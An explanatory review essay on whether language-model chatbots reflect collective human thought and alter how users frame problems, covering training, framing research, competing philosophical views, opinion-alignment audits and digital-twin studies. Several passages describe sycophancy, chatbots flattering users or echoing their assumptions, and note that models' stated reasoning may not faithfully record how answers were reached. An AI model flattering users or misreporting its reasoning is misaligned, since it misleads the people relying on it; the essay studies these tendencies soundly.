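# Do Language Models Reflect Collective Human Reasoning, and Do They Change How Users Frame Problems?

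## What it means for a chatbot to reflect human reasoning or to change a user's framing

A chatbot is a computer program that answers people in ordinary language. The best-known ones, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, run on large language models, which are statistical models of text that developers fit to more writing than anyone could read in many lifetimes. People wrote most of that text, so people often say that talking to a chatbot amounts to talking to humanity's accumulated thinking, or to a mirror. People also bring chatbots problems they have not yet worked out how to think about, and the conversation may change how they set the problem up. Researchers can test both ideas only once they have defined "reflect" and "framing" precisely.

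### From word prediction to chatbot

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. They take a large body of text, the training text, hide what comes next at each point, and adjust the model according to how badly it guessed. In an example from *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), a guide for researchers, a model given "The study found that" might assign 8 percent probability to "participants", 6 percent to "women", 5 percent to "men", and smaller amounts to thousands of other tokens. To write, the program draws one token from such a list, adds it to the text and repeats the step.

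The training text is a biased sample of what people think, because it includes only what people wrote down, mostly online, and what developers chose to keep. Those choices are unusually easy to examine in Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, because its makers publish the data for every stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a first stage of up to 5.9 trillion tokens. The team raised science, mathematics and software pages far above their natural share of the web, and repeated the pages that scored highest on a quality filter. A further stage used 100 billion tokens, well over half of them from sources the team labels synthetic, which usually means that another model wrote or rewrote the text. That stage is less than 2 percent of the size of the first, so most of the training text is still human writing.

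Commercial developers disclose less. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) lists more than 10 trillion tokens of text. The sources include Common Crawl (a public archive of web pages), material from partners, users' exchanges with products such as ChatGPT, and synthetic data from earlier OpenAI models. The summary does not give each source's share, so outsiders cannot work out how much of the text humans wrote.

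This stage produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. Given "How do I get my team to work harder?", it might well add four more questions of the same sort, as if filling out a web page of managers' complaints. Developers then use three more kinds of training to turn it into an assistant.

In instruction tuning, developers show the model example requests with good replies and train it to imitate them. According to Barolo, OpenAI used roughly 13,000 human-written examples to train InstructGPT, an early assistant. Current systems often use millions of examples, some written by people and some synthetic.

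In preference tuning, raters compare several replies to the same request, and developers adjust the model to make the kind of reply raters prefer more likely. Often a separate model learns to predict the raters' choices and then scores replies in their place. The raters may be paid workers, such as those Anthropic mentions in its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, or other AI models. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, lists unrepresentative human raters among the limits of this kind of training. Preference tuning also encourages sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or useful challenge.

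In reinforcement learning on checkable answers, the model attempts a task and a program checks the result. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to this kind of training, gives the examples of a mathematical answer that matches the expected one and software that passes its tests. The score does not depend on anyone's opinion or on resemblance to human writing, so a model can earn the reward with a method that appears nowhere in its training text. It does not follow, then, that a chatbot can only repeat people because it began by predicting their words.

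That leaves open how much human ideas still shape the result. In *Claude's Constitution*, which sets out the character Anthropic wants for Claude, Askell and Carlsmith expect Claude to normally reason with human concepts, because human writing played such a large part in its training. This is a developer's expectation, not a measurement. But it is reasonable, especially for a question like the manager's, which no program can mark right or wrong.

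### Three meanings of "reflect"

Suppose researchers ask 100 experienced managers the question about the team. Forty suggest incentives, thirty suggest clearer goals, twenty suggest a lighter workload, and ten ask whether effort is really the problem. (These numbers are invented.) A chatbot might reflect these managers by giving each answer about as often as they do. Researchers can test this by asking it the same question many times and comparing its answers with the managers'.

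A chatbot could instead reflect people by passing on what they have written. One that always recommends incentives does this, since plenty of people have recommended incentives in print, but it misses the sixty of the hundred managers who recommended something else. To test whether a chatbot is passing on what people wrote, researchers look for the source of its answer in the training text. They can do that with Olmo 3, but not with most commercial models, because they have no access to the text.

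The way a program draws its tokens is enough to make these two differ. Developers can set a number called the temperature, which sharpens or flattens the model's probabilities before each draw. If each of the four pieces of advice is a single token and the model has learned the managers' proportions exactly, replies at a temperature of 1 keep the proportions 40, 30, 20 and 10. At 0.5, the program squares each probability and rescales, which gives about 53, 30, 13 and 3. If it always takes the most likely option, incentives come up 100 times in 100. The minority view is still in the model, but hardly any user will see it. Barolo lists a bias towards average outputs among the limitations of these systems for this sort of reason.

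The remaining possibility is that the chatbot returns the user's own view. Researchers can test this by keeping the question fixed and varying what the user says they believe. If a manager who blames laziness gets a reply about laziness, and a manager who blames bad software gets one about software, the chatbot is mirroring its users. A chatbot that mirrored everyone perfectly would also match the range of its users' views once researchers pooled the replies, even though each user had heard only their own view. Researchers therefore can't tell from a match in the pooled replies what any one user gets back.

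### What a framing is

A framing is how someone sets up a problem. It consists of the question they ask, what they take for granted, and which considerations they treat as relevant. For example, a manager who asks "How do I get my team to work harder?" wants to know how to raise effort. The question's presupposition, which is what it takes as true without stating, is that the problem is too little effort. The question draws attention to pay, motivation, and supervision, but leaves out other possible considerations, such as a scheduling tool that loses orders.

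A reply that lists ten ways to motivate staff works within that framing. Framing acceptance means answering within the user's framing without questioning it, whether or not it is sound. This is not necessarily a fault. The manager may have already checked the scheduling tool and want only the list, but the reply would look the same if they had not checked.

*Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026), a test of how far the wording of questions moves models' answers, distinguishes three ways an assumption can enter a question, which also apply to the manager. The question may name a conclusion, as in "Is laziness the problem?" A neutral question may come with a slanted reason, as in "What is the problem, based on how early people leave?" Or both may happen at once, as in "Given how early people leave, is laziness the problem?" Kim and colleagues also distinguish sycophancy from reasoning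 from a false presupposition, which a model can do even when the user has expressed no opinion and applied no pressure. So training a model not to give in to displeased users does not necessarily train it to check a question's assumptions.

A changed framing is also easy to confuse with a changed answer or a changed opinion. Say the manager plans to pay a bonus, believes that young employees are less committed than their elders, and wants to know how to get more effort out of the team. After talking to a chatbot, the manager might:

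- drop the bonus in favour of weekly targets, while still thinking the young less committed and still looking for more effort. Only the answer has changed.
- stop believing that the young are less committed, but pay the bonus anyway and go on looking for more effort. Only the opinion has changed.
- begin to ask what is slowing the team down, look into the scheduling tool, and pay the bonus all the same because there is a backlog to clear. The view of the young is as before. Only the framing has changed.

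A researcher who recorded nothing except whether the manager paid the bonus would miss the second and third cases entirely.

Experimenters have begun to study these things separately. For *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), researchers wrote chatbot replies to 18 everyday dilemmas, varying the recommended decision and the value behind it independently, so that the same advice could come with different reasons. In the manager's case, one reply might recommend the bonus because it would raise output and another because the staff have earned it. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) measure value priorities, the relative weight a person gives to competing values in a particular judgement. They distinguish these from verdicts and from attitudes, which concern one particular issue. Value priorities relate to only one part of a framing, which considerations count.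 A manager could come to care more about fairness and still never doubt that effort is the problem.

### The framing effect

Psychologists use a similar phrase, "framing effect", more narrowly to mean a change in judgement caused only by rewording the same facts. Tversky and Kahneman (1981) gave the standard demonstration in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, using short questionnaires answered by students at Stanford University and the University of British Columbia.

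The students imagined that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people, and chose between two programmes. In one group, 152 students read that Program A would save 200 people, while Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. Of these students, 72 percent chose A, the safe option. In the other group, 155 students read that under Program C 400 people would die, while Program D had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22 percent chose C, and the rest chose the gamble.

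Programs A and C are identical, since if 200 of the 600 people live, 400 die. B and D are the same gamble, which also saves 200 people on average (one third of 600). Yet support for the safe option fell by 50 percentage points when the wording changed from lives saved to lives lost. Tversky and Kahneman explain this by how people value gains and losses. Each further life saved counts for a little less than the one before, so saving 200 people for certain looks better than a gamble on saving 600. Each further death also counts for a little less, so 400 certain deaths look nearly as bad as 600, and the gamble becomes attractive. They compare the reversal to the way the apparent relative height of two mountains can change with the viewer's position, even though their actual heights stay the same.

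They also define a "decision frame" as the decision-maker's conception of the acts, outcomes and contingencies that go with a choice. The frame depends partly on how the problem is worded and partly on the norms, habits and character of the person choosing. This is close to framing in the sense used here, and it shows why the framing effect is only part of framing. In the disease problem only the words change, so reversing one's choice between the two versions is inconsistent. The manager who starts to ask about the scheduling tool is looking at different facts, so it may be sensible for them to change their mind. Evidence that wording sways people or models therefore does not by itself show that chatbots change which problem people think they have.

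### How to read the experiments

The manager may not know whether a chatbot changed their framing, so asking them may not settle the question. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, participants' impressions of the chatbots did not predict whose value priorities had shifted. A chat log records what people really ask, but it cannot show what the manager would have thought by the end of the afternoon without the chatbot. If managers who use chatbots turn out to question their assumptions less than managers who don't, the reason may be that managers who already question their assumptions less are more likely to use chatbots.

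A randomised experiment with a control group deals with both difficulties. Researchers randomly assign people to use the chatbot or do something else, so the two groups start out alike on average, even in ways nobody measured. If the groups differ afterwards by more than chance would explain, the chatbot caused the difference. That effect is relative to whatever the control group did. Rahman and colleagues randomly assigned 200 US adults either to discuss a stranger's dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, or to read a fixed set of AI-generated considerations about it. Because both groups saw text from an AI, the comparison isolates what conversation adds to reading. It cannot show how either group would compare with people who had thought about the dilemma alone.

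Experiments on models are simpler than experiments on people in one respect. A person who has read both versions of the disease problem may notice that they describe the same choice, which is a good reason to use separate groups. A model can answer each version in a new conversation that doesn't include the other, so Kim and colleagues could turn 756 situations into 54,756 questions and give variants of the same case to the same model.

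Studies often report their results as an effect size, written *d*: the difference between two group averages, measured in standard deviations. (The standard deviation is a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average.) In the largest of the three comparisons that Rahman and colleagues made, the people who talked to a chatbot ended up 0.43 points away from the control group on the scale for value priorities. The standard deviation implied by their figures is about 0.84 points, so

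*d* = 0.43 ÷ 0.84 ≈ 0.51.

If the scores follow a bell curve, the average person in the chatbot group is further along the scale than about 70 percent of the control group, compared with 50 percent if there were no effect. The two groups still overlap heavily. *d* also depends on how much participants differ to begin with. The same 0.43-point difference would give a *d* of only about 0.26 if scores were spread twice as widely.

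## Four views of what a chatbot gives back to its user

People who compare chatbots to libraries, mirrors or colleagues make different claims about where a reply comes from and what it does for the reader. One view is that a chatbot gives its user access to what other people have thought. Critics answer that it distorts that thought. Researchers who study sycophancy suspect that it often repeats the user's own opinions, while more hopeful writers think it can help users notice what they have missed. Several of these people hold more than one view, but each view leads us to expect something different when a manager asks how to get a team to work harder.

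### Access to other people's thought

Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, group large models with older inventions and argue that it is a mistake to think of the models as intelligent agents, or as agents in the making. Writing, print and libraries let people use what others have found out. Markets and bureaucracies reorganise what people know so that millions of strangers can act on it together. The paper argues that large models do some of both.

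Their main example is a job applicant who asks a chatbot for help with a cover letter. On their account, the applicant is dealing, through the model, with thousands of earlier applicants, millions of other letter writers, and the workers who rated replies during preference tuning, even though the exchange appears to be with a machine.

*On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions* (Shalizi, 2025) explains that a language model samples its reply from the kind of text that tends to follow requests like the user's. If a job applicant asks for a letter and the result names the post, describes some relevant experience and closes by hoping for an interview, it does so because earlier letters did.

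A language model can write an application letter for a job that nobody may have applied for before, because in training it learned which different-looking contexts to treat as alike. Statisticians call this smoothing. Smoothing also determines which differences the model ignores, so someone applying to be night manager of an aquarium may get a letter that would suit a night manager anywhere. Researchers with access to both the model and its training text can estimate how much each document contributed to a reply.

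The applicant gets only a lossy summary of all those letters, which leaves things out and can't be used to reconstruct the originals. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Farrell and Shalizi compare this to a market price, following the economist Friedrich Hayek. If frost ruins part of the world's coffee crop, the price goes up, and a café owner in Leeds buys less coffee without having heard about the frost. The price summarizes what thousands of growers and traders know, but the owner can't infer from it that there was a frost, because a dock strike might have raised the price by the same amount. Prices also leave out some things entirely, such as the harm done by carbon emissions, unless a government taxes the emissions.

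A cover letter written by a chatbot loses information in much the same way. It keeps what many letters have in common, but the applicant can't tell from it who wrote those letters, what jobs the writers wanted or whether they were hired.

The analogy is weaker when it comes to correcting mistakes. A trader who misjudges the coffee harvest loses money, and tomorrow's price will adjust. Farrell and Shalizi note that developers update the largest models only at long intervals. If the applicant never hears back from the employer, that outcome doesn't reach the model directly. So there is less reason to trust a model's summary of cover letters than to trust the price of coffee.

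Summaries can also favour some people over others. In nineteenth-century Chicago, traders sorted grain into broad grades so that buyers didn't have to inspect every load. Grain elevator owners bought good grain from farmers and mixed just enough of it into worse grain to reach a more lucrative grade. The farmers felt robbed but had trouble explaining how, because the system looked purely technical. Farrell and Shalizi expect similar quarrels over language models, and think the losers may find it even harder to say what the summary has left out.

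A chatbot often misses whatever is unusual about a user's problem. Developers train a model to do well on average, so they accept worse results in rare situations in return for better ones in common situations. Its answers may not show when a situation is rare. For example, if most people who write about underperforming teams blame pay or morale, the chatbot may point a manager to those causes even when the real problem is a scheduling tool that loses orders.

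People who hold this view still think very highly of what models offer. In *Aware of All Internet Traditions*, Shalizi (2026) borrows the historian Jacques Barzun's distinction between intelligence, which belongs to a living person and dies with them, and intellect, which is intelligence stored in shared forms. The alphabet, for example, took great ingenuity to invent but is easy to learn. Shalizi describes generative AI as giving people access to this store, or at least to the outward forms of the traditions that are online. A lot of good work is formulaic. Scientific papers, for example, are easier to check because their parts come in the expected order. So a machine that has learned nearly all the formulas could make people considerably more capable without having any ideas of its own.

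If a chatbot only passes on what people have written, it is hard to explain how it can refer to something by a name that nobody has ever used for it. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) first defends the library view against an easier objection, that models write new sentences. A photocopied page of a biography refers to Shakespeare because its words trace back to a biographer who meant Shakespeare. A new sentence from a model can borrow its meaning in a similar way. Its words come from people's writing, and so does the pattern that makes them intelligible together, since a model that had learned from gibberish would write gibberish.

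But Lederman and Mahowald then asked ChatGPT to pick a historical figure, make up an unrelated name for that person and use it to state true facts about them. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a pamphlet against the French monarchy, took part in the Reign of Terror and died in the Thermidorian Reaction. This is evidently Robespierre. Presumably nobody had called him that before, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training text.

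A defender of the library view could say that the reference comes from the model's builders, the people who rated its replies, the user who set the task, or the reader who works out the answer. Lederman and Mahowald doubt that the user is essential, because the reply would still seem to be about Robespierre if a random process had typed the same request. They find the appeal to readers more promising, but point out that a reader can also make sense of words the wind has blown into sand, even though those words mean nothing. It would be simpler to say that the model intends the name to refer to Robespierre. According to interpretationism, a theory in the philosophy of mind, a thing has beliefs and intentions if they explain its behaviour well enough. For anyone who gives that theory some credence, the model's use of "Marion Starlight" is some evidence that models have intentions.

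This matters less to the applicant than to philosophers. A librarian also has intentions, yet most of what they tell people comes from books.

Discoveries by models are a bigger problem for the view. In Conversations with Tyler's *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that models now prove theorems and make small scientific discoveries that were not already on the internet. Gopnik, a psychologist, replied that besides facts, text contains patterns of reasoning, such as the steps people took to solve problems, and that models find these patterns and reproduce them elsewhere. She doubted that models would produce really novel insights. Collas's *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026) records that less than a year later, models had begun to refute long-standing conjectures and solve long-open problems.

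Gopnik could still be right that the patterns came from people. But if a model can reuse them to settle questions that no person could, "access to information other humans have accumulated" does not adequately describe what it offers. Gopnik's view is more convincing for cover letters and questions about unhappy teams, where the model can draw on little besides what people wrote and what raters liked.

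### A distorting mirror

Access to other people's thought is less useful if the part we see is small, old or distorted. *In a Mirror, Dimly*, a lecture by the philosopher Shannon Vallor on her book *The AI Mirror*, compares a learning algorithm to a mirror's glass, recorded data to the light that falls on it, and a chatbot's reply to the image. The reply looks intelligent because the data came from intelligent people, just as the face in a bathroom mirror looks alive even though there is no second person in the room.

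Shannon Vallor compares AI to a mirror, which can show only what light reaches. Hudson (2025), in *Shannon Vallor's The AI Mirror*, quotes her book as saying that training data heavily overrepresent the English language and young, white males in the Northern Hemisphere. A mirror can also magnify and distort what it shows. Vallor's examples include AI-generated images for the prompt "CEO", which depict a world where no woman has ever held the job.

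She also calls these systems rear-view mirrors, because all their data come from the past. When she asked language models for styles of art that nobody had invented, they suggested bio-sculpture, multisensory art and using technology to visualise emotions, all of which artists have tried. This is a weak test, since most people would do no better. The mathematical results also show that a model can sometimes go beyond its data, but mathematics has proof checkers, and nothing comparable exists for art or ways of living, which Vallor is mainly concerned with.

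Vallor fears harm to what the philosopher Wilfrid Sellars called the space of reasons, the shared activity of giving and asking for justifications. She says thinking needs room to move, and questions keep that room open. A chatbot that produces a confident answer within seconds fills it. She compares this to a catapult that flings a robot to the top of a mountain. The robot reaches the summit without climbing, and a person carried there on its back would learn nothing about climbing. By the same reasoning, the manager who receives ten good ways to motivate staff might be worse off than one who spent an hour wondering what was wrong.

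Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2026), in *The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought*, worry about what happens when hundreds of millions of people use the same few models. They trace the problem through training. The data already contain too much from dominant languages and ideologies, training then favours frequent, easily generalised patterns and smooths over rare ones, and preference tuning reduces variety again. The models' output leans towards the outlook of Western, liberal, well-off and highly educated men, and because it sounds neutral, it can be mistaken for what everyone thinks. People pick up these habits in their own writing, and developers then train the next models on that writing.

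Sourati and colleagues apply this to reasoning as well as style. Children of the Menominee, a Native American people, often group animals by ecological relationships such as a shared habitat. European-American children tend to group them by biological category. Neither method is wrong, and a team whose members use both has more ways to approach a problem. But developers mostly reward models for accuracy and seldom check whether they reason in more than one way.

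The favoured style, explicit step-by-step reasoning, has drawbacks even for a machine. Sourati and colleagues cite an experiment in which a simple rule correctly classified all but a few vehicles. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, took four times as long to learn the right labels when it reasoned step by step, because it stretched the rule to cover the exceptions.

They concede that some standardisation is useful because it makes coordination easier and can reduce prejudice against people who write in nonstandard dialects. They also list the long-term effects on reasoning as an open question, although several experiments have found that people who write with chatbots produce more similar work.

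Either argument could fail without the other. If developers trained a model on a perfectly representative sample of humanity, most of the complaint about dominant groups would no longer apply, but the sample would still come from the past. Hudson thinks the data will improve because developers have strong commercial reasons to want more and better sources. This may be too hopeful, since training would still favour whatever is common in the wider data.

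A harder question for both is what the image distorts. *From Bias to Positionality* (2026) argues that much cultural work has no neutral reference point, and that readers often value a writer for departing from neutrality. It proposes asking what position a model's text expresses, instead of how far the text departs from some correct version. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) attributes the cultural patterns in model output to the combination of data, architecture and alignment training, and denies that they reflect any coherent cultural mind. If so, "mirror" may be the wrong word, since there is no single original for the model to reflect.

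Critics of the models can answer by specifying what the models distort. Nobody knows what an undistorted cover letter would look like, but researchers can compare a model's answers with those of a stated group, such as the hundred managers. "Distorted" then has a definite meaning, though only relative to that group.

In *Review of The AI Mirror*, Story (2024) accepts the comparison with a mirror but asks why it should be a bad thing. Rituals, memoirs and historical novels also show people a selective image of themselves, and people value them because they help people understand themselves. Story also doubts that users will keep mistaking the reflection for a mind. The Cottingley photographs of fairies fooled Arthur Conan Doyle, but people have since learned what a photograph can and cannot prove.

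That is reassuring if the worry is that users will believe someone is behind the replies, but less so if the worry is how chatbots affect the way users frame problems. A manager can know that no one wrote the reply and still come away thinking that motivation is what matters.

### A mirror of the user

In the library view and Vallor's mirror view, the chatbot's words come from other people, and the user's request mainly selects among them. Researchers who study sycophancy think that the user has more influence and that the reply tends to follow what the user already believes.

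Shalizi's explanation of the cover letter accounts for part of this without assuming that the chatbot flatters the user. If a reply is a sample of the text that tends to follow the user's words, a question that assumes laziness will tend to get a reply that assumes it too, because people usually answer the question they are asked. Farrell and Shalizi see the same risk for officials who might use a chatbot to interpret government policy. Two officials could get radically different guidance because they chose different words or made different unstated assumptions, or because one had learned to steer the chatbot.

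A long conversation may make this worse. Farrell (2025), in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?*, describes an account by Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds that compares a chatbot to an odd player of Twenty Questions. An ordinary player chooses an object at the start. This one starts with a large set of possible objects, keeps only those that fit each answer it gives, and settles on one at the end. A chatbot likewise starts with a great many possible characters and approaches, and the dialogue narrows them down. On this account, twenty messages about idle staff would make a reply about the scheduling tool unlikely.

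Preference tuning adds to this tendency. Gopnik said on Conversations with Tyler that the training aims at what a human will like, whereas even a baby's learning aims at truth. People often like agreement, and some researchers have modelled the result as a biased choice of evidence, where the chatbot offers what one would expect to see if the user were right.

But chatbots also tell people things they didn't know, which an echo can't do. The manager might get back research on motivation that they had never come across. Those who hold the view can accept this and say that the chatbot returns the user's own conclusion or framing, supported by other people's material. If they are right, this kind of mirroring is harder to detect than an echo, because new facts look like independent confirmation even when the chatbot would have found equally good facts for a manager who believed the opposite.

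A chatbot can also help people by handing back what they said. ELIZA, the program that Joseph Weizenbaum described in 1966, imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning users' statements into questions. Hudson notes that it gave people an intense experience of being heard and understood, and asks what more anything would need in order to take part in the space of reasons. It would surely need to have reasons, which ELIZA did not. But a person who hears "Why do you think they are lazy?" may start to reconsider, while one who hears "You're right, they are lazy" probably won't, even though the user supplied the content in both cases.

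### A partner in thinking

Vallor gives one of the clearest descriptions of a chatbot that helps people think, but she doubts that many people will get to use one. She says developers could design AI tools to keep the space of reasons open. Such a tool might give users new questions to consider, or show them paths through a problem that other people have seen but they haven't. She thinks this rarely happens because companies sell the tools as a way to save effort, and because most users lack the time, skill or permission to adapt them.

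The case for optimism is that a chatbot can raise considerations a user would never think to search for. While the manager thinks the problem is laziness, they won't search for faults in scheduling software, and in a library they would go to the shelf on motivation. A chatbot can reply to a description of the whole situation, and it has learned from people who faced similar situations and saw them differently. The economist Brad DeLong, commenting on Shalizi's slides, says that the hardest part of a problem is often choosing which earlier thinker or tradition to apply to it, and he thinks that models have a built-in advantage at this.

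Farrell and colleagues are hopeful too, although they deny that models are agents. They suggest that models with different perspectives could debate one another and reach hybrid views, or could reveal gaps in human expertise worth bridging. Since models pick up subtle patterns in huge amounts of text, they might also find connections that no individual could see. Farrell quotes the literary scholar Ted Underwood, who compares generative AI to the invention of writing. Writing let people step back from language and examine it, and generative AI might let them do the same with genres and habits of thought.

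Neuman, whom *From Bias to Positionality* cites, makes the boldest claim, that models offer a view from everywhere because they contain representations of many social identities without living as any one of them. *From Bias to Positionality* objects that people already give models more credit than they deserve, and that talk of a view from everywhere hides the particular place a model's text comes from. This criticism is fair, but a chatbot can be a partner in thinking without having a view from everywhere. It only has to raise something relevant that the user has overlooked, which even a colleague with many prejudices can do.

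However, a colleague can answer for what they say. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) argues that in a conversation with a language model, meaning and accountability lie entirely on the human side. It reasons that this follows from what taking part in a language requires, so better technology would not change it. If that is right, a chatbot can be called a "partner" at most figuratively.

*The Epistemological Consequences of Large Language Models* (Hila, 2024) focuses more on how models affect their users. People can believe something because it came from a reliable source or because they understand the reasons for it. Hila argues that models can offer only the first kind of justification, because they pass on information whose reasons other people have already worked out. Users who settle for reliable answers have less incentive to seek understanding, and if enough people settle for them,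 a society loses some of its ability to check its beliefs. This is also a problem for the library view, because people who get answers from a model have less reason to read.

Hudson replies to this sort of argument that Sellars only required participants to be able to justify what they say, which language models seem able to do. Vallor told Nautilus that these justifications are fake, because a model asked to explain a conclusion makes up a plausible train of thought after the fact. Her objection is weaker against models that write out their working before they answer than against earlier chatbots, because the working can affect the answer. Even so, the working may not be a complete or accurate record of how the model reached its answer.

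The manager doesn't have to settle this. If a chatbot asks whether orders are reaching the team, the manager can check the scheduling tool. What they find there will justify their belief, whether or not the chatbot understood its own question. Hila's argument is much stronger when a chatbot gives a diagnosis and the manager accepts it. So the case for chatbots as partners depends heavily on how chatbots behave by default and what people do after reading the reply.

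A chatbot that is good for each user could still be bad for users as a group. Suppose a chatbot suggests to every manager in a city that they look at their software. Most hadn't thought of it, so they now have a wider view of their problem. But the chatbot has pointed them all to the same possibility, and if the real trouble is the bus timetable, they may take longer to find out. So Sourati and colleagues could be right about populations even if the optimists are right about individuals.

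### Where the views disagree about the facts

Experiments on chatbots won't settle whether a model means anything by "Marion Starlight", or whether accountability is part of what it is to converse. Most of the practical disagreement comes down to questions that researchers can investigate:

- **Do models' answers vary as people's answers do?** If a model is a lossy summary, it should do well on common opinions and badly on rare ones. Sourati and colleagues expect too little variety as well, and a lean towards Western and educated groups. A close match with a broad population, minorities included, would count heavily against them.
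- **Can models reason in ways that people have not?** The mathematical results suggest that they can where a program can check the answer. It is much less clear whether this carries over to questions like the manager's.
- **Does a chatbot point out a doubtful presupposition when nobody has asked it to?** A useful partner would do so fairly often. A mirror of the user would answer the question as it stands.
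- **What does an agreeable chatbot do to the user's beliefs?** People might discount its agreement, as they would a flatterer's. If they treat it as independent evidence, they will become more confident whether or not they are right.
- **Can a conversation change which considerations people weigh, even if the chatbot recommends nothing?** Someone who thinks of chatbots as reference works might expect little effect. But any summary draws attention to some things at the expense of others, so the lossy-summary account gives a reason to expect one.
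- **Do people go on examining a problem once they have a reply?** Vallor and Hila expect them to stop early. The optimists need at least some users to look further than they would have alone.
- **Do people who work with chatbots set up problems in more ways, or in fewer?** Researchers have to count this separately for individuals and for groups, because one can rise while the other falls.
- **Do any of these changes last?** The feedback loop that Sourati and colleagues describe requires people to keep the models' habits when they write and think without them. If the habits disappear when the chat window closes, people's unaided writing will not pass them on to the next generation of models, although text that they wrote with a chatbot still could.

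## Does model output match how people in general think?

Suppose 60 percent of people answer A to a question and 40 percent answer B. A model that always answers A agrees with the majority, and a researcher who checked only the commonest answer would give it full marks. But it never gives the answer that two people in five would give. To measure the miss, take the difference between the model's share and the people's share for each answer, add the differences up, and halve the total, because every answer too many for A is also one too few for B:

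½ × (|1 − 0.6| + |0 − 0.4|) = 0.4.

A model scores 0 if its answers match people's perfectly and 1 if it gives only answers that no person gives. A chatbot that always recommended incentives would score 0.6 when compared with the hundred hypothetical managers.

A model can also match the distribution of answers in a population without predicting which people give which answer. For example, if 60 percent of people answer A and the rest answer B, a model that picks A at random 60 percent of the time matches the overall split, but its answers don't help predict what any particular person would say. Much of the disagreement over whether models "think like people" comes from studies that use different standards. Some test whether a model gives the most common answer, some whether it matches the distribution of answers, and some whether it predicts who gives each answer.

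The match also depends on how researchers question the model. They can look at the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, or ask it to estimate what percentage of people would choose each one. According to *Speak vs. Know* (2026), the probabilities tend to concentrate on one or two options, while the stated percentages come closer to real survey results. So a model may have learned a good deal about minority views that its ordinary replies don't show. For example, a manager who asks what to do will probably hear about incentives, but might also hear about workload if they ask what different managers would say and how common each view is.

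### Whose opinions the models match

Training text doesn't represent everyone equally, although no one has a full count of who wrote it. *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* notes that models developed in the United States learn mainly from English-language and Western writing. Prolific forum posters are overrepresented compared with people who write little, write offline, or write in a language with few websites. This might affect what models say. Lin (2024), in *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research*, suggests that a model trained only on simplified Chinese text, the script of mainland China, would probably complete "Mao Zedong was" more favorably than one trained only on English. Lin adds that developers tune models to be accurate and helpful, which most people are only some of the time, rather than to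 match the average person.

Two studies from 2023 set the pattern for measuring whether models favor some groups' views over others. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put questions from American opinion polls to nine models and found that their answers were about as far from the US public's as Democrats' are from Republicans' on climate change. In *Which Humans?*, Atari and colleagues compared a model's answers with an international survey of values and found that the less a country resembled the United States culturally, the less its people's answers resembled the model's.

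Later audits follow much the same procedure. *Mind the Gap* (2026), which compares models with public opinion in Asia, counts the option each respondent chose, weights the respondents so that the sample resembles the population, and compares the resulting shares with the model's probabilities. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) covers more of the world. The eight models it tested came closest to opinion in English- and Spanish-speaking countries such as the United States, Canada and Chile, and were furthest from opinion in places such as Myanmar and Egypt. Asking in the local language brought the answers closer to local opinion in over 82 percent of 240 comparisons, which implies that the models had learned something about those populations that English questions did not bring out. The audit also compared the models with surveys from different periods,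 and they matched present-day opinion best. If models are a rear-view mirror, as Vallor describes them, they reflect the recent past, at least for survey opinions.

All these audits are limited by their use of multiple-choice surveys, in which pollsters have already chosen the questions and the possible answers. They can show whether a model gives the same answers as Egyptians, but not whether it would frame the issue as Egyptians do.

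### Copies of particular people

Some companies sell "digital twins", language models that are given a lot of information about a person and are supposed to answer in that person's place. If models reflect human thinking well, digital twins should work, because the model would supply what people in general think and the personal information would supply the rest.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* with 19 preregistered studies, publishing their plans before they collected the data. Each digital twin was GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, given one person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions about personality, politics, money and reasoning. The 1,784 people and their twins then answered the same new questions about topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing news articles, which produced 164 outcomes.

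Accuracy was 1 minus the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. The twins averaged 0.748, only slightly above the 0.734 scored by the same model with no personal information. Random answers scored 0.629. A version given only 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and party, scored 0.746. The difference between this version and the full twins was small enough to be chance.

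The full twins were better at distinguishing between people. Their answers had an average correlation of 0.197 with the humans' answers, compared with 0.145 for the demographic version and 0.080 with no information. A correlation of 0.197 is still weak, accounting for about 4 percent of the variation between people. Peng and colleagues explain how correlation can improve while accuracy stays the same. In their example, two people of similar background rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4. The demographic version predicts 3 for both, which is off by one point for each person. The full twins predict 3 and 5, which ranks the two people correctly but is again off by one point for each.

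The researchers also found patterns in the twins' errors. The twins were not individual enough, with answers that varied less than the humans' on 154 of the 164 outcomes. On average, their answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they were copying. They were closer still to the demographic version's answers, which shows that the twins relied on stereotypes. The twins best represented people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. They also trusted other people more than the humans did, were more willing to pay taxes for healthcare, and objected less to algorithms that screen job applicants.

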